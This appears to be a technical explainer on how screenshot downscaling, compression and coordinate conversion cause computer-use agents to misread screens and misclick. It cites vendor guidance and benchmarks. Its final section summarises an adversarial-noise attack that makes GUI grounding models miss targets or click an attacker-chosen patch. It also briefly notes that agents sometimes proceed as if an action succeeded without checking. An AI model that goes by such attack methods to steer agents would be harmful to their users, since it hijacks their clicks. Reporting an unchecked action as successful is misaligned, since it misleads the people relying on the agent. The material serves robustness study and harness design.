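# How screenshot resolution and compression affect the reliability of computer-use agents

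## How an agent sees a screen and clicks on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by viewing screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. Developers use these agents to fill in forms, test applications and do office work in programs that have no other interface for automation. The screenshots are interpreted and the actions chosen by a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs text. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so a separate program, the harness, captures the screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out the actions it returns.

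The agent has only the detail in the image it receives, which is usually less than the screen showed. Developers shrink and compress screenshots because large images are more expensive and slower to process, and because models accept images only up to a certain size. Most of the detail this removes is unimportant, but sometimes the next click depends on it.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on automatic backups. The agent has to tick a small checkbox in a settings window and then press Save.

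The harness captures the screen, a 4K display 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, then downscales the image to 1,280 by 720. The scale factor, the width of the smaller image divided by that of the real screen, is one third. The model receives the smaller image with the instruction, locates the checkbox and returns a left click at (500, 300), meaning 500 pixels from the left edge of the image and 300 from the top. The harness divides both numbers by the scale factor and clicks the real screen at (1500, 900). It then takes another screenshot so the model can check whether the tick has appeared, and the cycle repeats for the Save button.

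Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, calls this cycle the agent loop. It runs until the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit set by the developer. OpenAI documents the same exchange for its GPT models, in which the developer's code sends the task, carries out the actions the model returns, and sends back a screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends letting the model write short scripts instead of requesting single clicks, but the scripts in its desktop example still take screenshots and use screenshot coordinates.

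The model does not always see a new screenshot between actions, because both companies let it return several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch. In the settings window, a batch might consist of a click on the checkbox, a click on Save and a new screenshot. The model then plans the click on Save from a screenshot taken before the click on the checkbox. The harness should halt a batch when an action fails, but if the model clicks the wrong checkbox, the harness still returns "OK" because the mouse click itself worked. By the time the new screenshot arrives, the application has saved the wrong setting. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes continues as if an action had worked, without checking.

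A screenshot can leave out part of what is on the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of dropdown menus that the operating system draws outside the browser page. A screenshot of the page does not include them, so the model looks for a menu that is open on the screen but missing from its image.

### Pixels, patches and visual tokens

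A vision-language model divides an image into small squares called patches and processes each one as a single unit. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a patch for Claude measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one visual token, the unit used for both image processing and billing. The 1,280 by 720 screenshot becomes a grid of 46 by 26 patches, or 1,196 visual tokens. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers and processes these lists together with the words of the instruction.

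In Anthropic's example, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K screen shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is scaled down to 1,280 by 720. The checkbox then covers roughly 3% of the area of one patch, and the tick inside it covers less. The model has to determine whether the setting is on or off from a few pixels in one of more than a thousand patches.

Grounding means finding the screen position of the element that an instruction describes. Researchers usually test it one click at a time, by giving a model a screenshot and an instruction and checking whether the point it returns falls inside the target's outline. The model writes that point as text, and Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) points out that every later action depends on grounding and that the errors compound.

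Detail can disappear at four places on the way from the screen to the click:

- Resizing blends neighbouring pixels together, so that thin strokes and narrow gaps fade.
- Lossy file compression, such as JPEG, discards fine variation to save bytes and can leave smudges around letters.
- Cropping keeps one region and throws away the rest, including context such as the title of the window.
- Token reduction takes place inside the model, which drops or merges visual tokens to save computation.

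### Four errors that look alike

Suppose the run ends and backups are still off. Someone watching the screen can see that the agent failed, but not why. At least four things may have gone wrong.

| Error | In the settings window | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Misread | The model takes the empty box for a ticked one and goes straight to Save | The model's stated reasoning contradicts the screenshot |
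| Wrong element | The model clicks a similar checkbox one line down | The coordinate sits squarely on another element, and the reasoning aims there too |
| Bad aim | The model names the right checkbox but returns a point beside it | The reasoning is right, but the coordinate misses on the screenshot itself |
| Wrong conversion | The model returns (500, 300), and the harness clicks (500, 300) on the real screen | The coordinate is right on the screenshot, but the real click is 1,000 pixels too far left and 600 too high |

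A misread is an error about what is on the screen, and it may not lead to a click. A misclick is a click that lands outside the intended element, whatever the cause. The most useful way to tell the causes of a misclick apart is to draw the returned coordinate on the image the model received, which Anthropic recommends for any run that behaves unpredictably.

Faulty coordinate conversion is worth checking for early because it is easily mistaken for poor vision. Jahin and Parvez (2026), in *GUI-Primitives*, found this problem while testing commercial models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. The providers shrank large images on their servers, and the models gave coordinates for the smaller versions. Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 1,500 of 1,581 from GPT-5. Without that correction,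 even a perfectly aimed answer would have counted as a miss. In practice, the sign of a conversion error is that clicks all miss in the same direction.

When the conversion is correct, wrong clicks tend to land on another interface element. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 160,000 predictions from ten open models on five datasets and sorted the incorrect clicks by where they landed. Between 74% and 88% hit another element, compared with about 23% to 39% expected from clicks scattered at random. This is worse for safety because a click on empty background often does nothing, whereas an agent that presses "Pay now" when told to review an invoice spends money.

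These figures record where clicks landed, not which elements the models were aiming at. On a crowded toolbar, a badly aimed click at the right button will hit its neighbour. Still, two of the results suggest that models confuse one element with another. In every combination of model and dataset, the largest group of errors was clicks on elements well away from the target. Also, when at least two models failed on an example, two or more of them chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. Wang and colleagues describe a typical mix-up between a spreadsheet's formula bar and the browser's search bar, which are both white rectangles near the top of the screen.

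*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying what the agent intended, because it compares each action with the agent's stated reasoning. It records a grounding error only if the reasoning named the right target and the click still missed it. For GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the rate of misreading the screen was 73.1% and the rate of grounding errors was 27.5%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small click targets, the rate of grounding errors reached 70.0%. Another language model assigned these labels and could attach several to one task, so the percentages are more useful as a rough ranking than as measurements. They suggest that the mix of errors depends heavily on the interface. The categories can also be hard to separate. For example, one agent typed a formula into the "Total Hours" column instead of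 "Total Earned", which the paper classes as a misread but an observer would class as choosing the wrong element.

Whether a sharper screenshot helps depends on the type of error. It can plausibly reduce misreads and bad aim, and it may help a model tell similar icons apart. It can't fix a harness that converts coordinates wrongly, and it won't prevent every confusion between elements. When Wang and colleagues identified a target by its position ("the button above X") instead of its name, the accuracy of three 7-billion-parameter models fell by 27 to 56 percentage points on the same screens.

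### Acting on one still image

A person ticking the same checkbox watches the pointer arrive, sees the tick appear and leans closer if the print is small, but the agent looks at a still picture and acts on it after a delay. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this delay averages 6.51 seconds on OSWorld. If a dialog opens over the settings window during that time, the click lands on the dialog.

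A person can usually tell that a picture is blurred, but the model receives no information about what the harness removed from a screenshot. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata with an image, so Claude has no metadata showing whether a 1,280 by 720 screenshot came from a screen of that size or one three times as wide.

Models sometimes recognise when text is too small for them to read. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested seven models on printed codes, including many with text less than half the size the model needed. None of the models read any of these codes correctly, and they rarely claimed to have done so. This result may not carry over to agents, because the experiment asked the models whether the code was readable, while an agent told to tick a box and press Save isn't asked whether it can see the box clearly. Illegible text is also easier to notice than a missing tick,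 because it still looks like text, while a box whose tick has faded away in resizing looks like an ordinary empty box.

Models are poor at predicting how much accuracy they will lose when an image is degraded. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared each model's predicted loss with its actual loss under lower resolution, blur, JPEG compression and other conditions. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was a better forecast than the model's own prediction.

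A model can output click coordinates even when it cannot see the target, so a click does not prove that the model saw the target clearly. Jahin and Parvez gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B clear screenshots, heavily blurred ones and blank canvases. It hit the target 22.0% of the time on the clear screenshots, 16.7% on the blurred ones and 6.5% on the blank canvases. They infer that grounding relies more on the general layout than on reading the labels. They base this on one small model that scored low even on clear screenshots, so it is weak evidence about current commercial systems.

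### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

An agent can learn what is on the screen without looking at pixels by reading the accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that software exposes to screen readers, which read interfaces aloud for blind users, and to other programs. For the checkbox in the settings window, a good tree would give its type, name, state (not ticked) and exact position. This information doesn't degrade when the harness shrinks an image. According to *A11y-Compressor* (2026), such text descriptions allow more accurate grounding, screenshots carry richer visual context, and using both often requires more computation.

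The tree's weakness is that it depends on the diligence of each application's developers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured this in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of Android screens used to train and test agents. Among elements that show no text of their own and so need a written description, about 43% had no description. Among input controls, the group that includes checkboxes and switches, the share was 73%, or 69% if the hint text in an input field counts as a name. The figures cover only phones, not desktops, and they are upper limits because some of the unlabelled images are decorative. Even so, an agent that relies on the tree alone will often learn where a checkbox is but not what it does.

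The accessibility tree can also lose detail before it reaches the model. A large application may produce more entries than the model can take in. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) describes a web agent whose harness cuts the tree off at a fixed number of tokens, so the model doesn't see any entries past that limit.

Pixels, by contrast, are available for almost anything that draws on a screen, so many agents still depend on them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several operating systems, can supply the accessibility tree but uses only screenshots in its main protocol, to match what a human user sees. OpenAI offers developers a tool that reads page text and named controls, but it works only in browsers, while its screenshot tool covers both browsers and the desktop. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich themselves recommend recovering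 information from pixels to complement the tree. Agents can also check the two sources against each other if the application has a usable tree.

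## Resizing the screenshot and converting the click back

Shrinking the screenshot and converting the click back are simple calculations, but the rules differ between companies and sometimes between models from the same company. A harness that applies the wrong rule usually gets no error message and clicks in the wrong place.

### How Claude resizes an image

With Claude's patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the cost of an image *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high is:

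tokens = ⌈*w* / 28⌉ × ⌈*h* / 28⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, so a partly filled row or column counts in full. Each model has limits on the image's longest side and its token count. Claude 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, belong to what Anthropic calls the high-resolution tier, with limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. Older models such as Haiku 4.5 belong to the standard tier, with limits of 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens.

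Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the procedure:

1. If the image is within both limits, it keeps its size.
2. If it exceeds either one, Claude shrinks it to the largest size that satisfies both, without changing its proportions.
3. Claude adds blank padding on the right and bottom until both sides are multiples of 28.
4. The model returns coordinates in pixels of the resized image, counted from the top left corner.

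On the standard tier, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs 69 columns and 39 rows of patches, or 2,691 tokens, which is far over the limit. The largest size that fits is 1,456 by 819, with 52 columns, 30 rows and 1,560 tokens. One more pixel of width would add a 53rd column and bring the total to 1,590 tokens, which is over the limit. As with nearly all screenshots, the token limit determines the size here, rather than the limit of 1,568 pixels on the longest side.

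A developer who checks only the side lengths will therefore miss some screenshots that get resized. A laptop screen of 1,440 by 900 is under 1,568 pixels in both directions, but it needs 1,716 tokens, so a standard-tier model shrinks it to 1,389 by 868. Anthropic says this oversight is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

The padding can cause a smaller error. It extends the image from 1,456 by 819 to 1,456 by 840, but the screenshot occupies only the top 819 rows. A harness that uses 840 as the height when converting clicks will place a click near the bottom of a 1,080-pixel-high screen about 26 pixels too high, enough to miss a small taskbar icon.

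### OpenAI's detail levels and Gemini's grid

OpenAI's current models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The formula is otherwise the same, except that OpenAI multiplies the number of patches by 1.2 to get the number of tokens it bills. A setting called "detail" controls the resizing. On GPT-6 Astra it works as follows:

- "Low" shrinks the image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels.
- "High" shrinks it to at most 2,500 patches.
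- "Original" keeps its dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels.

GPT-6 Astra treats an image with no setting as "original". For computer use, OpenAI recommends "original" and advises against the other two levels.

The same image setting can mean different things on different models. GPT-5.4 defaults to "high", and its "low" setting can use more tokens than "high". On GPT-5.5, "original" allows at most 10,000 patches and 6,000 pixels on a side. A screenshot of a 5K screen (5,120 by 2,880 pixels) needs 14,400 patches, so it keeps its size on GPT-6 Astra but shrinks on GPT-5.5.

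OpenAI's sizing rules list models only up to GPT-6 Astra, but its computer-use examples already use GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-6.2 Sol example that returns a screenshot also sets the screenshot to "original". A developer who moves to one of these models can check the sizing by asking the model to locate a few marks at known positions.

According to Google's *Computer use*, Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4 models give the position of every click on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. To convert a position to pixels, the harness divides each number by 1,000 and multiplies it by the width or height of the screen. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, a click at (450, 120) on the grid becomes (648, 108).

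A grid position is a proportion of the image, so it stays correct even if the server shrinks the image first, although the image still loses detail. However, grid positions look like pixel positions. If a harness doesn't convert them on a 4K screen, a click meant for the middle, at x = 1,920, lands at x = 500.

The number of tokens Gemini uses for an image depends on a resolution setting rather than on the screen. The default is about 1,120 tokens, and the highest level, "ultra_high", uses about 2,240. Google recommends "ultra_high" for computer use in *Media resolution*, but developers have to choose it for each image. Because Google gives these budgets in tokens, not pixels, developers can't calculate how large a checkbox appears to Gemini.

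### What remains of a 16-pixel checkbox

The calculation is possible for Claude and GPT-6 Astra. The results in the table apply when the harness sends the full screenshot and the checkbox is 16 pixels wide on each screen.

| Screen | Model | Size the model sees | Billed tokens | Width of the checkbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 × 720 | Claude, standard tier | 1,280 × 720 | 1,196 | 16 px |
| 1,280 × 720 | Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,280 × 720 | 1,196 | 16 px |
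| 1,280 × 720 | GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 1,280 × 720 | 1,104 | 16 px |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 1,560 | 12.1 px |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,691 | 16 px |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2,448 | 16 px |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 1,560 | 6.1 px |
| 3,840 × 2,160 | Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 × 1,449 | 4,784 | 10.7 px |
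| 3,840 × 2,160 | GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3,840 × 2,160 | 9,792 | 16 px |

On Claude's standard tier, the two larger screens produce images of the same size. The 4K screen has four times as many pixels as the 1,080-pixel screen, so its screenshot is shrunk more and the checkbox comes out half as wide. A sharper monitor can therefore give the agent a worse view. Setting the operating system's display scaling to 200% offsets this by making the checkbox 32 pixels wide before the screenshot is resized.

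The harness can also shrink the image more than the model requires, as it did with the 4K screenshot in the settings-window example. The checkbox would have been twice as wide at the largest size a high-resolution Claude model accepts. On GPT-6 Astra, the "high" setting would shrink the 4K screenshot to about 2,100 pixels wide and the checkbox to just under 9 pixels. The "low" setting would shrink the checkbox to about 2 pixels.

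These figures describe the image but don't measure how much of it a model can make out, and models differ in how much accuracy they lose when detail is missing. The token counts are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because patch sizes differ and each company sets its own price per token.

### Converting the click back

As in the settings-window example, the harness divides the model's coordinates by the scale factor. That factor is hard to determine because it depends on the size of the image the model processed.

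Suppose a harness sends a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot to a standard-tier Claude model, which processes it at 1,456 by 819. The model returns x = 1,400 for the Save button. The developer may have read about the 1,568-pixel limit and assumed that Claude shrinks the image to 1,568 by 882, or may have left out the conversion back to screen coordinates.

| What the harness does | Where it clicks | Error |
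|---|---|---|
| Converts from a width of 1,456 (correct) | x = 1,846 | None |
| Converts from a width of 1,568 | x = 1,714 | 132 px too far left |
| Does not convert | x = 1,400 | 446 px too far left |

In both faulty cases, the error grows with distance from the top left corner. The wrong width puts each click about 7% short of its target, and the missing conversion puts it about 24% short. If the model returns x = 40 for the File menu, near that corner, the correct position is 53, but a click at 40 will probably still open the menu. A developer who tests the harness on that menu will conclude that it works, then see it fail on a Save button at the lower right. A better test uses targets in all four corners.

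If the error grows steadily across the screen, the scale is probably wrong, and the ratio between the actual and intended positions often shows which scale was applied. If every click is off by the same number of pixels, the origin is more likely to be wrong, as when the harness captures only the web page but measures clicks from the corner of the whole browser window.

Orgo, which provides virtual computers for agents, warns in its documentation that unconverted clicks from a downscaled screenshot all land short of their targets and that "nothing errors". Anthropic's sample code includes a common safeguard that refuses any click outside the display, but unconverted clicks pass this check because the coordinates of a smaller image always lie within the larger screen. The harness in OpenAI's introductory example has a stricter check, which looks up the position of the one button the agent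 may press and refuses any click outside it. This would catch a conversion error, but it only works when the developer knows in advance which elements the agent may click.

A coordinate that falls outside the page sometimes reveals a scaling error. In *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Emile described a browser page 810 pixels wide on which the model wanted to click at x = 968. Emile guessed that the coordinates referred to an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the clicks landed correctly after being converted on that basis. The conversion changes x = 968 to 766. A returned value of 500 would also have been wrong, since it should have become 396, but it would have looked normal because it falls within the page. OpenAI shut down the model on July 23, 2026, according to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless,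 which hosts browsers for agents.

Anthropic recommends moving any point that falls slightly outside the image back to its edge before converting it. That is reasonable for an overshoot of a pixel or two. For a value as far outside as Emile's, it would hide the error and click at the edge of the page, so a harness should treat a large overshoot as a fault and stop.

### Retina screens, stretched images and rounding

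On Apple's Retina displays, one unit in mouse coordinates spans two physical pixels in each direction, so a screenshot is often twice as wide and twice as high as the area those coordinates cover.

A laptop might have mouse coordinates of 1,440 by 900 and screenshots of 2,880 by 1,800. The harness shrinks a screenshot to 1,280 by 800, and the model picks the centre, (640, 400). Scaling this back to the size of the original screenshot gives (1,440, 900), which is the bottom right corner of the screen in mouse coordinates. The harness must also divide by two to reach the centre at (720, 450). Without that step, clicks aimed at the right half or the lower half of the screen land outside it. A check on the screen's boundaries will catch those clicks, but it will miss clicks aimed at the upper left quarter, which land on the screen at twice the correct distance from the upper left corner.

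A harness that changes the screenshot's aspect ratio needs separate horizontal and vertical scale factors to convert clicks back. For example, resizing a 1,920 by 1,080 screen to 1,024 by 768 shrinks the width to 53% and the height to 71%. If the harness uses the horizontal factor for both, a click at the centre of the image lands at (960, 720), which is 180 pixels too low.

Even when the harness converts the coordinates properly, the model sees distorted shapes. The square checkbox becomes about 8.5 pixels wide and 11.4 high. Anthropic lists distorted proportions among the causes of clicks that land near the target but miss it. Its sample code from May 2026 resizes every screenshot to 1,280 by 720 by default, which makes a screenshot from a 2,560 by 1,600 laptop a tenth too short for its width. The code scales horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, so clicks still convert correctly.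 Its alternative setting keeps the original proportions.

Rounding is a lesser problem. When a 4K screenshot is resized to 1,456 pixels wide for Claude, each pixel in the image covers 2.6 on the screen. One step on Gemini's grid covers 3.84 pixels across the same screen, compared with 1.92 on a 1,920-pixel screen and 1.28 on a 1,280-pixel one. A model that aims at the centre of a target and rounds to the nearest step will be off by at most half a step, or about 2 pixels in the worst of these cases. The edge of the checkbox is 8 pixels from its centre, so rounding alone won't cause a miss. Rounding can matter for very thin targets, such as the line an agent has to drag between two spreadsheet columns. A line 3 pixels wide on a 4K screen can fall entirely between two steps of Gemini's grid.

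### When the server resizes without warning

A developer whose harness resizes the screenshot at least knows the resulting size. If the company's server resizes it instead, the image loses detail and the model's coordinates no longer match the scale of the original screenshot, but the response doesn't indicate either change. Anthropic's guidance of May 2026 called this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It advised developers to shrink screenshots before sending them, and said this helps more than almost any other optimisation.

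GPT-5, one of the models whose answers Jahin and Parvez had to rescale, uses an older scheme that first fits an image into a 2,048-by-2,048-pixel square and then reduces its shorter side to 768 pixels. This shrinks a 4K screenshot to 1,365 by 768 pixels, about a third of its original width.

A harness that doesn't convert click coordinates can work for months and then fail when the developer changes models. Suppose it has its own click tool and sends 1,920 by 1,080 screenshots to Claude Opus 5.5 as ordinary images. That model accepts them at full size, so the coordinates need no conversion. The developer then switches to Haiku 4.5 for some simple tasks without changing the harness's code. Haiku belongs to the standard tier, so the server shrinks every screenshot to 1,456 by 819, and the click coordinates are now 24% too small.

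The server normally shrinks an oversized image, but long tasks can run into a stricter size limit that applies once a request contains more than 20 images, including earlier screenshots that the harness resends. Anthropic advises keeping each side within 3,000 pixels to stay under this limit. A harness that sends 4K screenshots and keeps them all may work for the first 20 and then fail.

Anthropic has since replaced some of the silent resizing with errors. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, the change came on August 19, 2026, when a new version of its computer use tool came out of beta. With this version, the server rejects any screenshot that exceeds the model's limits, and the harness has to shrink it and try again.

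Earlier versions of the tool also required the developer to declare the display size, which could differ from the size of the actual screen, the image the harness sent, or both. The new version doesn't take a display size, and coordinates always refer to the full screenshot that the harness returned. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 support the earlier tool only on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so silent resizing is still possible there and on older models.

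By default, the server still shrinks oversized images sent outside the computer use tool, but developers can now turn this off. If they set "oversized_image" to "error", the server returns an error with the largest dimensions that would fit instead of resizing the image. For a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot on the standard tier, those dimensions are 1,456 by 819. If a request names several models, such as a main model and a fallback, the image has to fit the limits of all of them. In the Haiku example, this option would have produced an error on the first request instead of a series of wrong clicks.

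These errors don't catch every mistake. If the harness shrinks a 4K screenshot to 1,280 by 720 and then clicks at the unconverted coordinates, the server returns no error, because the image is an acceptable size and the server has no information about the size of the real screen.

OpenAI also rejects images, but for a different purpose and at a much higher threshold of 30,000 patches after any resizing. At "original", a 4K screenshot needs only 8,160 patches, while an 8K screenshot (7,680 by 4,320) needs 32,400 and is rejected. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 image on GPT-5.6, which the server rejects at "original" but shrinks and accepts at "high". Switching to "high" therefore removes the error but brings back silent resizing. For coordinate-sensitive work, OpenAI recommends shrinking the image in the harness and converting the coordinates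 there.

A harness that works with both OpenAI's models and Claude needs separate screenshot sizes for each. OpenAI reports that when developers must shrink a screenshot, its models perform strongly at 1,440 by 900 and 1,600 by 900, but both sizes are too large for Claude's standard tier.

### Finding the cause of a miss and choosing a size

Anthropic publishes a table that matches symptoms to likely causes. In brief:

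| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks all miss in one direction | The harness doesn't convert coordinates, or ignores the doubling on a Retina display | Convert by the ratio of screen size to screenshot size |
| Clicks land near the target but miss | The target is tiny, a 4K screenshot lost detail, or the image has distorted proportions | Let the model zoom in, capture a smaller area, keep the proportions |
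| Clicks land on the wrong element | The instruction is ambiguous or similar elements are nearby | Describe the target's position, use smaller steps |
| Clicks are inaccurate everywhere | The resolution is too low | Try 1,280 by 720 |

The May 2026 version of this table also listed silent downscaling as a cause of one-directional misses and general inaccuracy. The current version does not, because the new tool rejects images that would have been downscaled. The May version also listed placing the screenshot before the instruction as a cause of one-directional misses. Anthropic still recommends putting the instruction first, so that the model already has it when processing the image.

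The May guidance recommended resizing screenshots to 1,280 by 720 for the Claude 4.6 family and 1,920 by 1,080 for Opus 4.7, for which it reported a meaningful improvement from the larger image. It warned against anything below 960 by 540. Calculating the largest permitted size for each screen brought only a modest gain over a fixed 1,280 by 720. Sonnet 4.6 handled heavy shrinking better than Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 largely closed that gap.

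In its current documentation for the tool, Anthropic recommends resolutions of 1,024 by 768 or 1,280 by 720 for desktop tasks, and 1,280 by 800 or 1,366 by 768 for web applications. It advises against going above 1,920 by 1,080, although the newest models accept images up to 2,576 pixels wide. This advice comes without published accuracy figures, so it is best used as a starting point for a developer's own tests.

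Part of the May code is now out of date because it calculates the largest permitted image from a limit of 3.75 megapixels instead of counting tokens. For a 2,560 by 1,600 laptop screen, it produces an image of 2,449 by 1,530, which needs 4,840 tokens, 56 more than the high-resolution tier allows. The new tool would reject that screenshot. Anthropic's current reference code counts tokens and produces an image of about 2,420 by 1,512.

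The resizing method seems to matter much less than the size. Methods differ in how they blend neighbouring pixels. Anthropic compared the Lanczos filter in Pillow, a widely used Python image library, with macOS's built-in sips tool and other common methods, and reported identical click accuracy. Drawing a grid of coordinates over the screenshot didn't reliably help either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tested the crudest method, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest without blending, and can erase a thin line completely. The finding concerns ordinary screens, not images designed to look different after resizing.

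## Small targets and small text at low resolution

Correct coordinate conversion places a click at the point the model selected, but the model can only select targets that are still visible in the downscaled screenshot. Small text, thin lines and icon details disappear first.

### What averaging does to thin strokes

When a harness shrinks a screenshot to a third of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of nine old ones, three across and three down. Most resizing methods give the new pixel something close to the average brightness of that block. With black text on a white page, simple averaging has these effects:

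- A vertical stroke one pixel wide covers three of the nine pixels, so it becomes a line only one-third as dark.
- A minus sign six pixels long and one pixel thick becomes a grey dash about two pixels long.
- A decimal point of two by two pixels becomes a single pixel that is 44% dark if it falls inside one block. If it falls where four blocks meet, it becomes four pixels that are each 11% dark, which is nearly white.
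- A digit 12 pixels tall shrinks to 4 pixels. An 8 differs from a 3 only in the short strokes that close its left side, and these now darken one or two pixels slightly.

Two identical prices in a column can look different in a low-resolution screenshot, one with a visible decimal point and one without, because they line up differently with the pixel grid.

Under the Nyquist sampling theorem, a grid of pixels can represent a repeating pattern, such as alternating strokes and gaps, only if each repeat spans at least two pixels. When a screenshot is shrunk to a third of its width and height, each repeat must therefore span at least six of the original pixels, but the strokes and gaps of small screen text often repeat every three or four. *Saliency Preservation in Low-Resolution Grayscale Images* (2017) explains that software has to blur away such fine patterns before shrinking the image. If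 the software skips the blur and keeps every third column, a line one pixel wide survives at full strength one time in three and otherwise disappears. Regular textures can also turn into false patterns, an effect called aliasing.

Enlarging a downscaled image doesn't restore the lost detail. A stroke on the left, in the middle or on the right of a block of pixels produces the same grey pixel, so the model can only guess from context. Guessing works well for words, because "Sa_e" next to "Cancel" is almost certainly "Save", but badly for numbers, because 318.50 and 818.50 are equally plausible amounts. Icons can be just as ambiguous. A muted microphone may differ from a live one by a single diagonal line, and an unsaved document from a saved one by a dot on its tab.

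### Why misreads are harder to notice than misclicks

An agent copying amounts from receipts into an expense form might misread 318.50 as 818.50. It would then type 818.50 into the correct field and press the correct button. The form would accept the number, and the next screenshot would show 818.50, as the agent expected. If it missed a minus sign, it would enter a refund as a charge, and if it missed a decimal point, it would multiply the amount by a hundred.

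A misclick usually leaves more evidence than a misread. The wrong menu or tab opens, and the agent has a chance to notice this in the next screenshot and go back. The exceptions are clicks that take effect at once, such as on Delete or Pay, where a mistake can do more damage than most misreads.

Missed clicks and misread text need different checks. A harness can test whether a click fell inside the intended button, but this won't catch a misread, because the clicks can all land correctly. Catching a misread requires a second source for the same fact, such as the field's text in the accessibility tree or a total that the numbers must add up to.

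*OS-Omni* lists selecting the wrong target and misreading text as separate failures of agents that work from screenshots alone. Wrong selections, such as a neighbouring button or spreadsheet cell, are especially visible in dense office files, diagrams and phone settings. Misread text and labels are more typical of forms and calendars, so an agent that fills in forms can be unsafe even if it clicks accurately.

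### The same screenshots with fewer pixels

In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) isolated the effect of resolution by changing only the number of pixels in screenshots from ScreenSpot-V2. This dataset contains phone, desktop and web screenshots, and each instruction has one target, either text or an icon. They tested grounding models with about 7 billion parameters. When they lowered the limit on the number of pixels, accuracy fell from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround-V1 and from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas-Base-7B.

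Zhao and colleagues write the lower limit as "256x784", which is almost certainly a budget of 200,704 pixels in total rather than a width and height. That budget equals 256 patches of 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels each). It is also the area of a 448 by 448 image, the input size of Qwen-VL. The third model in the study, SeeClick, is a version of Qwen-VL, and they describe the limit as equivalent to SeeClick's. Under this budget, a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot would shrink to about 597 by 336 pixels, and a 16-pixel checkbox to about 5 pixels.

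The table gives the percentage of targets each model found.

| Target | OS-Atlas, high | OS-Atlas, low | UGround, high | UGround, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1 | 72.4 | 96.2 | 94.5 |
| Phone, icons | 73.0 | 41.2 | 83.9 | 70.1 |
| Desktop, text | 92.8 | 48.5 | 94.9 | 85.1 |
| Desktop, icons | 66.4 | 26.4 | 75.7 | 55.0 |
| Web, text | 89.3 | 43.2 | 91.9 | 65.8 |
| Web, icons | 78.3 | 37.4 | 78.3 | 50.7 |
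| Average | 82.3 | 44.9 | 86.8 | 70.2 |

UGround lost less than 2 points on phone text but 26 on web text. Phone interfaces are simpler and use larger controls to suit fingers, so their text can lose more pixels and stay readable. Icons were harder than text at both resolutions, but models didn't always lose more points on them. On desktop screens, for example, OS-Atlas lost 44 points on text and 40 on icons.

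Under the same pixel limit, UGround found 70% of the targets and OS-Atlas found only 45%. The reduced images must have held enough information to locate at least 70% of the targets, so missing detail can't explain all of OS-Atlas's loss. Much of it came from how that model handles small images. This is a reason to test each model separately instead of looking for one minimum resolution for all of them.

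Zhao and colleagues also tested random noise, blur, shifted colours and altered contrast, but these mattered much less. The largest loss was 5.27 points, for OS-Atlas under blur. This comparison depends on how strong they made each disturbance.

All three models are now outdated. A model that Alibaba released in 2026 finds 97.5% of the ScreenSpot-V2 targets at normal resolution, and the size of the drops in the table is a poor guide to how much accuracy it would lose at low resolution.

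### Adversarial noise at low resolution

The same study tested adversarial noise, small pixel changes that an attacker calculates to mislead a model. The study limited these changes to 16 steps on a colour scale from 0 to 255, so they are hard for a person to see.

In the untargeted attack, the noise was meant to make the model miss. The attack's success rate is the share of the model's accuracy that it removed. In the targeted attack, the noise had to make the model click inside a patch at the top left that covered 0.04% of the image, smaller than most icons.

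| Attack | Model | High resolution | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | OS-Atlas | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| Untargeted | UGround | 41.3% | 70.9% |
| Untargeted | SeeClick | not tested | 72.7% |
| Targeted | OS-Atlas | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Targeted | UGround | 9.9% | 23.3% |
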